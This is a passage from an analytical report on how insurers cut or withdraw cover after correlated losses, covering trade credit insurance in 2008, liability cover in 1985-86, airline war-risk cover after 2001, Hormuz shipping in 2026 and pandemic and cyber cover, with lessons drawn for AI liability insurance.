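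Holley ran a smaller rival of the big three and had an interest in criticising them. The criticism is still useful because it is based on how much of the loss the insurance absorbed. Even in the worst year, the claims ratio was 87%, so customers as a group paid in more than they got back. But a ratio of 120% on the 2009 premiums would have cost insurers about €1.7 billion more, after a crisis that had already taken a fifth of their equity.

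### How much cover the insurers withdrew

Nijhout told Godier that insurers withdrew only 5% to 6% of credit limits in 2008 and 2009, and compared this to a 5% fall in GDP. In the Australian trade press article *Companies in crisis amid credit insurance vacuum*, Atradius likewise spoke of "a small percentage" of its fastest-growing risks. ICISA's president gave a larger figure in *Increased Demand for Trade Credit Insurance, Challenges Ahead* (2010), saying that insured exposure had dropped by some 10% in 2009, to €1.8 trillion, in line with lower trade.

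In a Confederation of British Industry survey in early 2009, 72% of responding manufacturers found it harder to get cover. A food supplier told Cripps and Ball that insurers would drop dozens of its customers at a time, then more a few days later. According to Insurance Times' *Troubles continue in trade credit sector*, Alan Duncan, the opposition's business spokesman, said about 12,000 small businesses had lost cover in the last week of November 2008 alone.

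All of these accounts could be accurate, partly because even a small percentage of the credit limits in force was a large number. ICISA's members had about 20 million limits in force, so 5% to 6% of them would be 1 million to 1.2 million cancellations.

The cuts were also concentrated in certain sectors. A hypothetical insurer might have 1,000 limits of €100,000 each, 100 of them on retailers and builders.

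| | Retail and construction | All other sectors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits before the crisis | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Limits cancelled | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| Limits halved | 30 | 60 | 90 |
| Limits left alone | 30 | 825 | 855 |
| Fall in insured exposure | 55% | 5% | 10% |

This insurer could truthfully say that it had cancelled only 5.5% of its limits and that its exposure had fallen by 10%. The second figure is higher because it also counts limits the insurer reduced but did not cancel. A toymaker that sold mainly to high-street shops would still have lost more than half its cover.

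A typical supplier also has cover on many customers, so it is quite likely to lose cover on at least one. If each supplier had 20 insured customers and the cancellations fell at random, 68% of suppliers would lose at least one limit entirely, which is close to the CBI's 72%. The real share was probably lower because cancellations clustered in a few sectors, but the CBI's question also covered higher prices and refused applications, and a refusal does not count as a cancellation. An Atradius director said at the time that companies would find it "nearly impossible" to get cover on customers in difficult sectors.

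Insured exposure is also a poor measure of lost protection because it adds up all limits, whether or not suppliers are using them. The ESRB estimates that suppliers in EU countries used only about 40% of their limits just before the pandemic. If the share was similar in 2008, an insurer could have halved many limits without removing cover from any current invoice, and suppliers would have noticed only when they tried to ship more. But insurers also granted new limits throughout the crisis, so the cuts must have totalled more than the net fall of 10%.

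Nijhout's comparison with GDP does not show that the cuts were proportionate. In mid-2009, forecasters expected world GDP to shrink by about 2% that year, and even if the cuts had matched GDP more closely, we would not know whether suppliers had asked for less cover or insurers had refused it. *Loss Shocks in Export Credit Insurance Markets* (van der Veer, 2019), by an economist at the Dutch central bank, says that insurers did reduce supply in 2008, but that nobody outside the industry could measure the shortage well because insurers publish no current figures on quantities or prices. Insurers probably cut cover modestly on average and severely in a few sectors. The severe cuts are more relevant to AI, since a sector-wide failure would also concentrate insurers' losses in one sector.

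### The effect on trade

Economists have tried to work out how much of the collapse in world trade in late 2008 and early 2009 was due to lost insurance. The best data on private cover come from a single leading insurer. *The Private Export Credit Insurance Effect on Trade* (van der Veer, 2015) uses that insurer's records of the exports it covered between each pair of countries from 1992 to 2006. Across several trade models, more insured exports led to more exports overall, and each euro of insured exports went with more than one euro of total exports, about €1.30 according to the ESRB. So insurance seems to support some trade beyond the sales it covers.

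The data end two years before the crisis. In an earlier version of the work, from 2010, van der Veer extended the result to 2008 and 2009 and estimated that the withdrawal of cover caused 5% to 9% of the drop in world exports. The estimate assumes that exporters responded to a sudden, worldwide loss of cover much as they had to smaller changes in calmer years. It also depends on how much cover insurers withdrew, which the industry and its customers dispute.

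*Testing the Trade Credit and Trade Link* (Auboin and Engemann, 2012) uses quarterly data on insured trade credit and imports in 91 countries from 2005 to 2011. The credit data come from the Berne Union, an association of more than 70 private insurers and government export credit agencies, which records the credit limits its members have granted on buyers in each country. Insured credit began to fall one quarter before imports did. The loss of insurance may have reduced trade, or companies may have expected fewer orders and asked for less insurance.

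To tell these apart, Auboin and Engemann worked in two steps. They first predicted each country's insured credit, using insurers' recent claims there and the amount of money in the economy among other factors. They assumed that claims and money affect imports only through the supply of credit. They then tested whether the predicted credit explained imports in the following quarter. In simplified form, the result is

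ln(imports) = 0.4 × ln(insured credit one quarter earlier) + effects of GDP, the exchange rate, the crisis and the country

A 1% fall in insured credit reduces imports by about 0.4%. Insured credit fell by 27.8% between the second quarter of 2008 and the first quarter of 2010, and multiplying this by 0.4 gives a fall in imports of about 11%. The three main estimates of this multiplier range from 0.32 to 0.41, which would put the fall between 9% and 11%. The effect of insured credit on imports was no stronger during the crisis than at other times.

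Van der Veer's 5% to 9% is a share of the fall in exports, while the 11% is a share of imports themselves, so the two results aren't directly comparable. *Export credit agencies to the rescue of trade finance* (Chauffour and Saborowski, 2010) reports that trade fell by 36% from the second quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2009. On that figure, van der Veer's estimate comes to about two or three percentage points, while eleven points would be nearly a third of the fall. The periods don't match exactly, but that doesn't explain so wide a gap.

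The higher estimate probably overstates what insurers did. Claims rise when buyers in a country go bankrupt, and bankrupt buyers stop importing whether or not anyone insures them. More money in an economy can also raise imports directly. Either effect would undermine the assumption behind the first step. Auboin and Engemann also use insured credit as a stand-in for all trade credit, so their 11% may include the effect of banks lending less.

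The Berne Union data may understate private insurers' cuts because they include government agencies, which tried to expand their cover in the crisis. The data also record limits in dollars. The euro lost roughly 15% of its value against the dollar between mid-2008 and early 2010, so a limit in euros would have shrunk in these figures even if the insurer had not changed it.

Falling demand explains most of the fall in trade, about 80% according to research cited by Auboin and Engemann. Chauffour and Saborowski found that total export credit insurance, including long-term cover, fell by only 15% while trade fell by 36%, which is evidence against a general shortage of insurance. Short-term cover, which insurers can cut quickly, fell by 22%. Hallaert (2011) also doubted the wider concern about trade finance, which includes bank credit, and pointed out that the shortfall estimated in late 2008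 was less than 0.2% of world trade.

Van der Veer's later study supports a middle position. In the same insurer's records, when the claims ratio on exports between two countries doubled, the share of those exports that the insurer covered fell by about 11% on average, and premiums rose by about 4%. ICISA's claims ratio almost doubled in 2008. If insurers reacted as they had before, the share of trade they covered would have fallen by about a tenth while trade itself was shrinking. However, the insurer cut cover more when its losses were larger, so the average from earlier years may understate the cuts in 2008.

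## Why insurers cut cover when losses arrive together

An insurer may cut cover after heavy losses because it no longer has enough capital to back its policies, or because it has learned from the losses that those policies were riskier than it thought. An insurer short of capital may drop sound customers along with weak ones, but it will want them back once it has rebuilt its capital. An insurer that has changed its mind about a risk drops only the customers exposed to that risk, and it may not want them back for a long time.

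### When capital runs short

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trade credit insurer has €500 million of capital and must hold capital equal to at least 5% of the exposure it keeps. It can then keep up to €10 billion of exposure. It passes half of its business to a reinsurer, so its customers have €20 billion of cover in total. A recession costs it €100 million, a fifth of its capital, the same share that Moody's estimated credit insurers lost after 2008.

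| | Capital | Required ratio | Exposure the insurer can keep | Total cover | Fall in total cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | €500m | 5% | €10.0bn | €20.0bn | |
| After the loss | €400m | 5% | €8.0bn | €16.0bn | 20% |
| A rating agency also demands more capital | €400m | 6% | €6.7bn | €13.3bn | 33% |
| The reinsurer also cuts its share from 50% to 40% | €400m | 6% | €6.7bn | €11.1bn | 44% |

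The loss is only 1% of the exposure the insurer had kept, but it forces a 20% cut because each euro of capital was supporting €20 of exposure. If weak buyers account for €3 billion of the total, dropping all of them would not be enough even before the rating agency and the reinsurer react, so some sound buyers would have to lose cover too.

The insurer could avoid all this by raising €100 million from investors. If it could always do so cheaply, its past losses would not affect how much cover it sold. Winter (1994), in *The Dynamics of Competitive Insurance Markets*, and Gron (1994), in *Capacity Constraints and Cycles in Property-Casualty Insurance Markets*, helped to develop the capital explanation, which assumes that insurers can't always raise money cheaply. After a disaster, an insurer knows more about its unpaid claims than investors do, so they may suspect it is selling shares because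 those claims are worse than it admits.

Insurers seem to raise surprisingly little money after losses. Gron and Lucas, in *External Financing and Insurance Cycles*, found that insurers issued somewhat more shares and debt when capital was low, but the amounts were small compared with their losses. Insurers relied mainly on later profits. Yet share prices fell much less when insurers issued shares than when industrial companies did, so investors' suspicion probably doesn't fully explain why insurers raise so little.

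The economist Jeremy Stein argues in a comment published with *The Pricing of U.S. Catastrophe Reinsurance* (Froot and O'Connell, 1999) that it is expensive for an insurer to hold so much spare capital that it never needs to raise money after a disaster. The US taxes the interest on that capital twice, and shareholders may worry that managers with billions to spare will sell underpriced policies just to make the company bigger. A capital shortage therefore occurs only if capital is expensive both to raise after a disaster and to hold beforehand.

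One way to test this explanation is to look at insurers' profits. If insurers charge more only because they expect more claims, the extra premiums should go to those claims, whereas if capital is scarce, insurers that still have some should earn more from it. Using data on four lines of insurance, Gron found that unexpected falls in capacity raised both prices and profitability. *Evidence of Capacity Constraints in Insurance Markets* (Gron, 1994) also reports that between 1949 and 1990, insurers' margins grew faster when capacity was low, and that capacity then grew again.

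### When losses change the estimate of a risk

A loss also gives an insurer reason to raise its estimate of the risk. Suppose an insurer is 90% sure that the yearly chance of a shock is 0.5%, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the true figure is 5%. Its overall estimate is then just under 1% a year. If a shock occurs, the insurer should raise the probability it gives the 5% figure from 10% to about 53%, because a shock was ten times as likely if that figure was right. Its overall estimate triples to 2.9%.

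More capital would not lower that estimate, and quiet years would lower it only very slowly, because most years would be quiet whichever figure was right. With these numbers, the insurer would need about 50 years without a shock to return to its original estimate. It could learn much faster by finding out what caused the shock and whether the cause remained.

Uncertainty may also explain why some customers can't buy cover at any price. *Availability Crises in Insurance Markets* describes crises in which prices rise dramatically and insurers may still ration cover at the new prices. If insurers were only short of capital, prices should rise until demand fell to what they could supply. But an insurer that can't tell good risks from bad may decline to quote at all, because the customers who accept a very high price may be the ones who expect to claim.

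### What a hurricane does to the price of earthquake cover

A heavy loss uses up insurers' capital and changes their estimates of risk at the same time, so it is hard to tell which caused a cut in cover. Froot and O'Connell separated the two effects by comparing different types of risk. Insurers may learn a lot about hurricanes from one in Florida, but they should learn little about earthquakes in California. The same reinsurers' capital backs both risks, so if earthquake cover also becomes more expensive and scarcer after a hurricane, the likely reason is a shortage of capital.

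They studied 489 contracts that a large broker, Guy Carpenter, arranged for 37 American insurers between 1970 and 1994. They measured price by dividing each premium by the contract's expected loss, which they estimated by simulating 1,250 years of earthquakes, fires and storms. They measured quantity as the expected loss that an insurer passed on to reinsurers.

Froot and O'Connell found that after a $10 billion catastrophe, prices rose by 19% to 40% over the following year and the quantity of reinsurance fell by 5% to 16%, depending on how they measured exposure. These figures cover all contracts, including those with little exposure to the catastrophe. When they tested by region, an insurer that did all its business in the stricken region paid only about 4% more than one with no business there. They conclude that insurers did revise their estimates of the risk, but that capital explains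 most of the change in prices.

Hurricane Andrew, which cost insurers $20 billion in August 1992, gives a simpler comparison. Over the next year, prices rose most for the insurers with the least exposure to hurricanes. Stein found this comparison more convincing than the main analysis, where errors in measuring exposure could exaggerate the role of capital.

Other explanations are possible. Andrew might have led reinsurers to distrust their models of every kind of disaster, in which case new information would also raise the price of earthquake cover. Reinsurers might also have used their market power during the shortage to charge as much as they could, but *On The Pricing of Intermediated Risks* (Froot and O'Connell, 1997) finds that market power cannot fully explain the prices. The evidence for the capital explanation is still strong, at least for reinsurance against natural disasters.

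### How one trade credit insurer reacted to claims

The closest equivalent for trade credit insurance is van der Veer's 2019 study of loss shocks. It uses records from one of the three big insurance groups, which show how much each national subsidiary charged, paid in claims and insured.

The difficulty is that claims usually rise when trade is in trouble for other reasons. Van der Veer (2015), in *Loss shocks and the quantity and price of private export credit insurance*, an earlier version of the study, explains how fixed effects deal with this. These are terms in a statistical model that absorb whatever a group of observations has in common. In simplified form, the model is

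share of exports insured = effect of claims + country pair + exporting country in that year + destination country in that year

For German exports to Poland, the country-pair term removes the effect of anything constant on that route, such as long-standing ties between German and Polish companies. The yearly terms remove the effect of anything that affected all German exporters or all Polish buyers that year, such as a recession in Poland. The model then tests whether the insurer covered a smaller share of German exports to Poland when claims on those exports were unusually high. Because the model uses the share of exports insured, a fall in trade does not by itself count as a cut in cover.

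When the claims ratio doubled, the insurer then reduced cover by 11% on average, for example from 10% of the exports on a route to about 8.9%. Premiums rose by only 4%, probably because the insurer could cut limits at once but usually had to wait for renewal to raise prices.

The 11% figure could reflect either explanation, since claims on a route both cost the insurer money and give it information about the route's buyers. The model is also likely to miss much of the effect of a general capital shortage. If the group ran short of capital and its German subsidiary cut cover everywhere, the yearly term for Germany would account for the cut.

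The insurer reacted more strongly to larger losses, and after an extreme loss in one market it also became more sensitive to claims on exports to other markets. Both findings favour the capital explanation. Van der Veer takes the second as a sign of capital constraints, though an extreme loss might also have made the insurer doubt its judgement of other countries.

The insurer's records stop before the crisis, and the industry's claims ratio averaged only 43% in the five years before 2008. The study therefore shows how one insurer reacted to losses in particular markets, and its results may not apply to a year in which losses rose almost everywhere.

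### Which explanation fits 2008

The most direct evidence for the capital explanation in 2008 is a remark Godier quotes from an unnamed market observer, who thought credit insurers had entered the crisis with "too much exposure for their capital base". Reinsurers, risk managers and rating agencies then threatened downgrades unless the insurers cut their exposure, and credit limits stagnated in 2009 and 2010.

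This account comes from one anonymous source, but it is plausible. Aon's figures suggest that insurers had taken on much more exposure for less premium before the crisis. Cover stagnated in 2010 even though claims fell by more than half that year. If insurers had been reacting only to the condition of buyers, they should have raised limits as buyers recovered, though weak demand could also have kept limits down.

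Capital explains the earliest cuts less well. Insurers began reducing cover for Woolworths' suppliers in the summer of 2008, before the heavy losses of the last quarter, and they had good reason to worry about Woolworths in particular. Insurers can also act before they suffer losses. The ESRB notes that they may drop the riskiest buyers as soon as they expect claims to rise across the economy.

The simple model above also predicts too large a cut. An insurer with no spare capital that lost a fifth of its capital would have to cut its exposure by a fifth, but ICISA's members cut theirs by only about 10% in 2009. They may have had some spare capital, or their regulators and rating agencies may have temporarily let them hold less capital against their exposure.

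Political risk insurance, which covers foreign deals against political events, also paid for defaults by banks in countries such as Kazakhstan during this crisis. Louis Habib-Deloncle, chief executive of the insurer Garant, told Godier that the market collected about $1.8 billion in premiums in 2008 and faced claims of $3.5 billion to $4 billion. Claims were therefore about twice premiums, a much worse ratio than in trade credit insurance. Yet he said that neither insurers nor reinsurers withdrew capacity afterwards.

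Habib-Deloncle stressed that most of these claims were unrelated. A bank's default in Kazakhstan gives insurers little reason to expect a loss on a deal in Bahrain, whereas the failure of several retailers in one autumn gives them reason to worry about every other retailer. Insurers also recovered much of the money, which eventually brought the net cost below the year's premiums. So a heavy loss does not always lead insurers to withdraw cover. It seems to matter more whether they expect further losses from the same cause, and how much of their capital they have already lost.

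Both explanations are consistent with the quick recovery by 2010. According to ICISA, premiums exceeded claims by about €0.7 billion in 2009 and €3.6 billion in 2010, before running costs, so insurers could rebuild capital from profits. Fewer buyers were also failing. But there is little sign that the crisis permanently changed insurers' view of the risk. Mike Holley of Equinox Global thought insurers had learned little. If 2008 had convinced them that trade credit was much riskier than they had thought, they would probably have kept their prices high.

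The pandemic offers some further support for the capital explanation. According to Deutsche Bank's *Export credit insurance in crises*, the industry was well capitalised when the pandemic began, and new export cover reported to the Berne Union rose by 1.5% in 2020. However, governments were supporting the market by then, and the Berne Union's figures include public agencies, so it is unclear how much insurers' own capital contributed to the difference from 2008.

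Insurers probably chose which limits to cut first in 2008 based on news about individual buyers and sectors. Pressure on their capital then led them to cut more widely, and for longer, than that news alone would have justified. They knew from experience that companies fail in recessions, so they had little reason to keep withholding cover once the economy improved and they had capital again.

### Insurers that never enter

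No insurer has been willing to start covering some risks. Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) show in *Nondiversification traps in catastrophe insurance markets* that this can happen even when insurers together have enough capital to make a market work. In their model, they assume that losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme losses are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. They also assume that insurers have limited liability, so their owners can lose only what they invested.

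As a simplified example, suppose several insurers each cover a different region against a disaster that would cost £1 billion and has a 2% chance of happening each year. The disasters are independent of one another. Each insurer can afford to lose £100 million, and they share all losses equally through reinsurance.

| Insurers sharing losses | Disasters in one year that would ruin them all | Yearly chance of ruin |
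|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 1 | 9.6% |
| 10 | 2 | 1.6% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 6 | 0.05% |

Sharing losses with four others makes each insurer less safe, because a disaster in any of the five regions would ruin all of them. Limited liability makes sharing even worse for the owners. A disaster costs the owners of an insurer working alone £100 million and leaves its customers to bear the rest, but if five insurers share losses, the same disaster costs all five sets of owners £100 million each.

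If insurers will accept at most a 1% chance of ruin, none will enter alone or in a group of five or ten, but all would join a group of 20 or 50. An insurer deciding first cannot be sure that 19 others will follow, so each can reasonably stay out. Ibragimov and colleagues suggest that a central agency could help by coordinating entry.

Coordination works only if the risks diversify once enough insurers share them. The trap may therefore explain why there is no market for some large but separate risks, but it is a much weaker explanation where a single cause could produce most of the losses.

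Customers can also keep such a market from starting. According to *Catastrophe insurance equilibrium with correlated claims* (2015), customers who know they would all claim together may buy less cover when it is very cheap, because low premiums may leave the insurer without enough money to pay everyone. A higher price can therefore make the policy more attractive. Market failure can then become a stable outcome.

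### A large loss in a new line of insurance

In a new line of insurance, the two explanations are harder to separate, because investors charge more to back a poorly understood risk. Winter (1991), in *The Liability Insurance Market*, attributed the recurring shortages of American liability insurance to uncertainty and unequal information. Eling, Kartasheva and Ning (2024), in *The supply of cyber risk insurance*, argue that insurers covering hacking and computer failures depend on money from their own corporate groups because rare but extreme losses, uncertainty about losses and unequal information make outside capital so expensive.

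A US tax reform in 2017 provided a way to test this by making it more expensive for American insurers to reinsure with their own affiliates abroad, mostly in Bermuda. Compared with other insurers, those that relied on such reinsurance had their cyber premium growth drop by 14% in 2018, 30% in 2019 and 22% in 2020. The tax had no significant effect on their other lines of insurance, for which outside capital was presumably easier to find.

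Even so, the American cyber market grew from $1 billion in premiums in 2015 to $7.2 billion in 2022. Insurers can sell cover for a risk they understand poorly if customers will pay enough for it. The typical insurer's premiums were about 2.3 times its claims and legal costs for stand-alone cyber policies, compared with about 1.1 times for the wider class of liability insurance that includes them.

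When insurers leave because they can't estimate a risk, profits elsewhere may not bring them back. In a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, Cummins and Weiss report that American liability premiums rose by 78% in 1985 and 68% in 1986, while many customers could not get cover. Pollution liability, where insurers found future claims especially hard to estimate, still had no well-functioning market when they wrote. Medical malpractice insurance had recovered from an earlier crisis, but only after states changed their liability laws and new mutual insurers entered the market. So insurers may return before they have more claims data if a change in the law makes losses easier to predict.

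A capital shortage can end once profits or new investors replace the lost money, as they largely had within about two years of the 2008 crisis. But trade credit was the main business of the three big groups, whereas a new line is usually a small part of what an insurer sells. Cyber insurance, for instance, brought in only 0.8% of American property and casualty premiums in 2022. A disaster in such a line might use up little of an insurer's capital but still leave it without a risk estimate it trusts. Cover could then stay scarce for longer than it did after 2008, even though insurers would have ample capital to sell it.

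## Withdrawals in other lines of insurance

Liability insurers usually can't withdraw cover as quickly as trade credit insurers did in 2008, so past withdrawals of liability cover may be a better guide to what would happen with AI liability insurance.

### American liability insurance in 1985 and 1986

By the spring of 1985, some American organisations could not buy liability insurance at any price. Day care centres, nurse-midwives, truckers, town governments and toxic waste sites had particular trouble finding cover. A paper in the files of the Alaska Legislature attributes the shortage partly to reinsurers. Lloyd's of London kept losing money in North America and sharply cut the reinsurance it sold to American insurers, which then had to accept less business.

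Insurers declined to renew some policies and cancelled others partway through the year. By October 1985, regulators in several states had issued letters and directives in response, according to a list kept by the Alaska Legislature. Other customers stayed insured, but for much smaller amounts. *Puzzles of the Tort Crisis* (Priest, 1987) reports that insurers cut the city of Hartford's cover from $31 million to $4 million. Mississauga, in Canada, paid twice as much for less than half the cover.

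The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits government programmes for Congress, later surveyed buyers, agents and brokers to find out how common such experiences were. GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1988) found that most organisations had kept their cover throughout but paid much more for it. Large organisations' median premiums rose by 43% to 214% in 1986, depending on the type of cover, though insurance still cost them only 0.6% of their revenue on average. The severe shortage was in environmental liability, where nearly three quarters of large organisations needed basic cover and could not buy it. More than 23% of respondents to one questionnaire had lost a policy covering their directors and officers. GAO designed the survey to show typical experiences, so it could have missed small groups with much worse problems.

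Insurers also changed what a standard policy covered. Asbestos and some other hazards can take decades to cause illness, and some courts had ruled that every policy in force between the first exposure and the illness might have to pay. A person exposed to a dangerous chemical for 15 years could therefore have a claim under 15 policies. In January 1986 the Insurance Services Office introduced new commercial liability forms that limited such claims.

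GAO's *Liability Insurance* (1986) describes the main changes. Insurers could now offer a claims-made version, in which they could exclude a specific earlier event, such as a known chemical leak. An aggregate limit now applied to every type of cover, and the pollution exclusion became wider. By late September, 39 states had approved both the claims-made and the occurrence versions. The Insurance Services Office had been working on the revisions since the mid-1970s, before the crisis gave them momentum.

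The new forms did not change policies that insurers had already sold, so insurers still had to pay valid claims under their old occurrence policies. They fought over asbestos and pollution claims in court for decades.

George Priest, a law professor at Yale, blamed the crisis on the expansion of companies' legal liability since the 1960s. He argued that as courts held companies responsible for more kinds of injury, expected claims varied more between companies in the same insurance pool. Suppose three companies have expected claims of $10,000, $20,000 and $60,000 a year, and each will pay up to 50% more than its own figure. If the insurer can't tell them apart and charges each the average of $30,000, the safest company leaves. The average for the other two is $40,000, which is more than the $20,000 company will pay, so it leaves too. Only the riskiest company still buys cover, at $60,000.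 On this account, exclusions and lower limits help keep companies in the pool, because they remove the losses on which its members differ most.

Priest's explanation does not easily account for the timing. Courts had expanded liability gradually over two decades, but premiums jumped within a year or two. Lower interest rates explain some of the jump, because insurers invest premiums until they pay claims. To pay a $100 claim in five years, an insurer needs about $52 today if it earns 14%, roughly the yield on long-term US government bonds in 1981. At 8%, close to the yield in 1986, it needs $68, or 31% more. Many large organisations faced much bigger increases than that. A shortage of capital could explain much of the rest, particularly as reinsurers were cutting back at the same time.

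Some critics suspected collusion instead. In 1988 a group of states sued insurers and reinsurers, alleging that they had conspired to impose the new policy terms, and the defendants eventually settled.

Priest's argument best fits pollution cover, which remained scarce after other lines had recovered. Changes in insurers' capital and in interest rates better explain why so many premiums rose together and why the wider crisis had eased by about mid-1987.

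### Airline cover after 11 September 2001

Airlines buy war-risk insurance against terrorism, hijacking and sabotage as well as war. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers considered the risk so small that they added liability cover for these events to ordinary policies for about two cents a passenger, according to FlightGlobal. They could cancel this cover on seven days' notice, and on 17 September they told airlines around the world that they would do so from 24 September.

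They offered replacement cover at the same time for $1.25 a passenger, but only up to $50 million for injury and damage to people outside the aircraft. Banks and aircraft lessors required at least $1 billion. GAO's *Aviation Assistance* (2003) estimates that the yearly cost of war-risk cover for the 14 largest American carriers rose from about $12 million to $719 million. Without more cover, most large airlines would have had to stop flying, so governments agreed to insure losses above $50 million.

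The cancellation did not affect claims from the attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Aviation War Risk Insurance* puts the aviation industry's hull and liability losses from that day at about $5.6 billion, adjusted for inflation. Insurers had also learned that a hijacker could use an airliner as a weapon, which meant their old price for liability cover was far too low.

Airlines thought the new price was far too high. Christopher Duncan of Delta Air Lines calculated that even paying for all the damage on the ground would cost airlines about 35 cents a passenger. Insurers replied that the charge also had to cover future attacks, and that aviation insurance had been losing money for years. Both sides stood to gain from their own figures, and nobody could estimate the chance of another attack with much confidence.

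Private cover returned fairly quickly for airlines that could pay. Within about six months, the American insurer AIG offered $1 billion of cover, at first for the equivalent of $3.10 a passenger and then for about $2.25. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Airline insurance available* describes a later programme for British Airways, KLM, Virgin Atlantic and others that covered up to $1 billion per event and $2 billion in total.

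Most American airlines nevertheless bought government cover until 2014. Congress had tied the price of that cover to what airlines paid before the attacks, so private insurers would have struggled to compete even with ample capacity. The 13 years before American airlines began to return to private insurers are therefore weak evidence of how long the shortage lasted.

The *Special Group on Aviation War Risk Insurance First Meeting Report* (2001), from the United Nations aviation agency ICAO, records repeated warnings that any new attack would trigger another cancellation of cover within seven days. Some ground-handling companies still had no cover in December 2001. But insurers do not always use their right to cancel. PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers Not Pulling Airline Cover* (2003) found no rush to cancel airlines' policies on the eve of the Iraq war.

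### Ships in the Strait of Hormuz

After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, insurers used a similar right. Iran threatened to attack ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. Shipowners insure the ship itself, called the hull, against war damage and buy liability cover separately, usually from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which are insurers owned by their members.

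Dyson (2026) reports that by 3 March, all 12 clubs in the group that covers 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage had given 72 hours' notice that they would cancel part of their war cover in the Gulf. This was much narrower than a general withdrawal of liability insurance. Mertens (2026), in *Notice of Cancellation in respect of non-mutual War Risk Business*, explained that the West of England club was cancelling war cover for charterers and for owners who paid a fixed premium, along with some optional extras. Its members' ordinary mutual cover continued. The club acted because its own reinsurers had cancelled, and within days it arranged for the affected customers to buy the cover back.

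One club, Skuld, cancelled cover because it expected its reinsurers to withdraw capacity at short notice, according to Argus Media's *Skuld, NorthStandard cancel some Mideast cover* (2026).

Hull cover for a voyage through the Strait of Hormuz was almost impossible to find on 3 March. Bloomberg Law's *War Insurance Available for Ships Crossing Hormuz, LMA Says* (2026) reported that insurers were making offers two days later. Then the fighting worsened, and on 12 March the UK P&I Club's reinsurers gave it 24 hours' notice that they were cancelling the bought-back liability cover for the strait. The club's customers had held standing cover for ships in the Gulf, but Beveridge (2026), in *Extension of Cover for War Liabilities in the Persian/Arabian Gulf*, told them that they would now need approval and an agreed price before each passage through the strait.

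The table shows how the price of hull war cover changed. The figures come from Dyson, Insurance Journal, *Hormuz Ship Insurance Demand Drops as Owners Get Nervous* (2026) and LaRocco, *War Risk Claims Top $2 Billion as Shipping Attacks Spread Beyond Hormuz* (2026).

| Time in 2026 | Price as a share of the ship's value | Cost for a $100 million tanker |
|---|---|---|
| Before the war | About 0.25% | $250,000 |
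| 3 March, Gulf voyages avoiding the strait | Up to 1% | $1 million |
| Mid-March | About 5% | $5 million |
| Height of the conflict | Up to 10% | $10 million |
| Shortly before attacks resumed in July | Below 2% | Under $2 million |
| After attacks resumed in July | 2% to 6% | $2 million to $6 million |
| Early September | Up to 10% | $10 million |

These are headline prices, and owners who made no claim often got a large discount.

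Shipping through the strait almost stopped in March, and people disagree about whether insurers caused this. CSIS argues that the loss of P&I war cover made the strait too risky for shipowners. The Lloyd's Market Association (2026), which represents insurers at Lloyd's, blames the danger to crews instead. It surveyed the main marine war insurers in the week after the fighting began, and 88% of those that responded were still willing to insure hulls. The association has an obvious interest in this conclusion, and insurers that are willing to offer cover may still charge more than shipowners will pay.

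Later events support the association, though. When attacks resumed in July, shipowners asked for fewer quotes even though insurers were still offering terms. By November, Middle East oil exports were approaching pre-war levels while attacks on tankers were increasing (Longley, Soon and MacDonald, 2026, *Iran Intensifies Hormuz Tanker Attacks Just as Oil Prices Slide*). Most owners willing to sail could apparently get insurance.

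By September insurers had received more than 70 war-risk claims worth about $2 billion, yet capacity had grown. In April the insurer Beazley led a group at Lloyd's that offered $1 billion of extra cover, according to Alliance News' *London insurers launch USD1 billion war cover for Hormuz shipping* (2026). Chubb led another in June with up to $400 million, as Insurance Journal's *Chubb Leads New Lloyd’s War Risk Consortium for Hormuz Shipping* (2026) reported. High prices attracted capital to this market, where insurers could reprice the risk every few days.

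Insurers also kept adjusting their exclusions. After the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, began attacking ships linked to Saudi Arabia, insurers excluded any ship with a Saudi connection from standard liability cover for charterers. Charterers of these ships could still buy cover, but at a much higher price.

The Lloyd's Market Association says the right to cancel keeps war cover cheap in peacetime. The same was probably true of airline cover, which cost two cents a passenger. An insurer that could not change its terms once a war began would have to charge for the risk of war every year. Customers therefore get a low price in quiet years but bear the risk of a sudden increase.

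### Communicable disease after 2020

War cover came back within days or months, but pandemic cover mostly has not. *Insurability of pandemic risks* (Gründl, Guxha and colleagues, 2021) reports that when COVID-19 closed businesses in 2020, insurers paid claims under policies that explicitly covered such losses, such as event cancellation insurance. Insurers disputed many claims for business interruption, the income a company loses when it has to close. Much of this was silent cover, under policies that were written with fires and floods in mind and neither explicitly included nor excluded pandemics.

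Courts then decided who would pay. In Britain, the financial regulator brought a test case on behalf of policyholders, and in January 2021 the Supreme Court ruled largely in their favour. American courts mostly sided with insurers, because the typical policy there required physical loss or damage to property. Many American policies also contained a virus exclusion that the Insurance Services Office had introduced in 2006, after the SARS outbreak, so insurers had withdrawn some of the cover 14 years before the Covid-19 pandemic.

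Insurers could limit their future losses without cancelling policies, by adding exclusions when each policy came up for renewal. In 2020 the Lloyd's Market Association published model clauses excluding communicable disease, and reinsurers added similar exclusions to their own contracts. Property insurers then had a strong reason to exclude the risk too, since they would otherwise have borne it without reinsurance. These exclusions have largely stayed in place.

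Gründl and colleagues estimated what private insurers would charge for a hypothetical policy that replaced small businesses' lost revenue, or their workers' lost wages, during a pandemic. They measured the losses with American data from 2020 and applied a pricing model based on natural disaster insurance. The markup over expected losses would be as high as in the most expensive fifth of the natural disaster market. It could be even higher, because a pandemic, unlike a natural disaster, can strike every region at once.

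They also tested a scheme that spread the losses over 50 years, which private insurers would find hard to run without a government. It halved the expected shortfall (the average loss in the very worst years), but the shortfall was still far larger than for natural disasters. Pandemic cover could therefore stay limited long after insurers had recovered from their 2020 losses, because the next pandemic would again produce most of its claims at once.

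### Cyber insurance, where the market stayed open

Cyber insurance is the best evidence that insurers can keep covering a fast-changing technology risk. The market took about 20 years to mature, according to CSIS. It began with narrow exclusions in ordinary policies in the late 1990s, and separate cyber policies became common in the 2010s.

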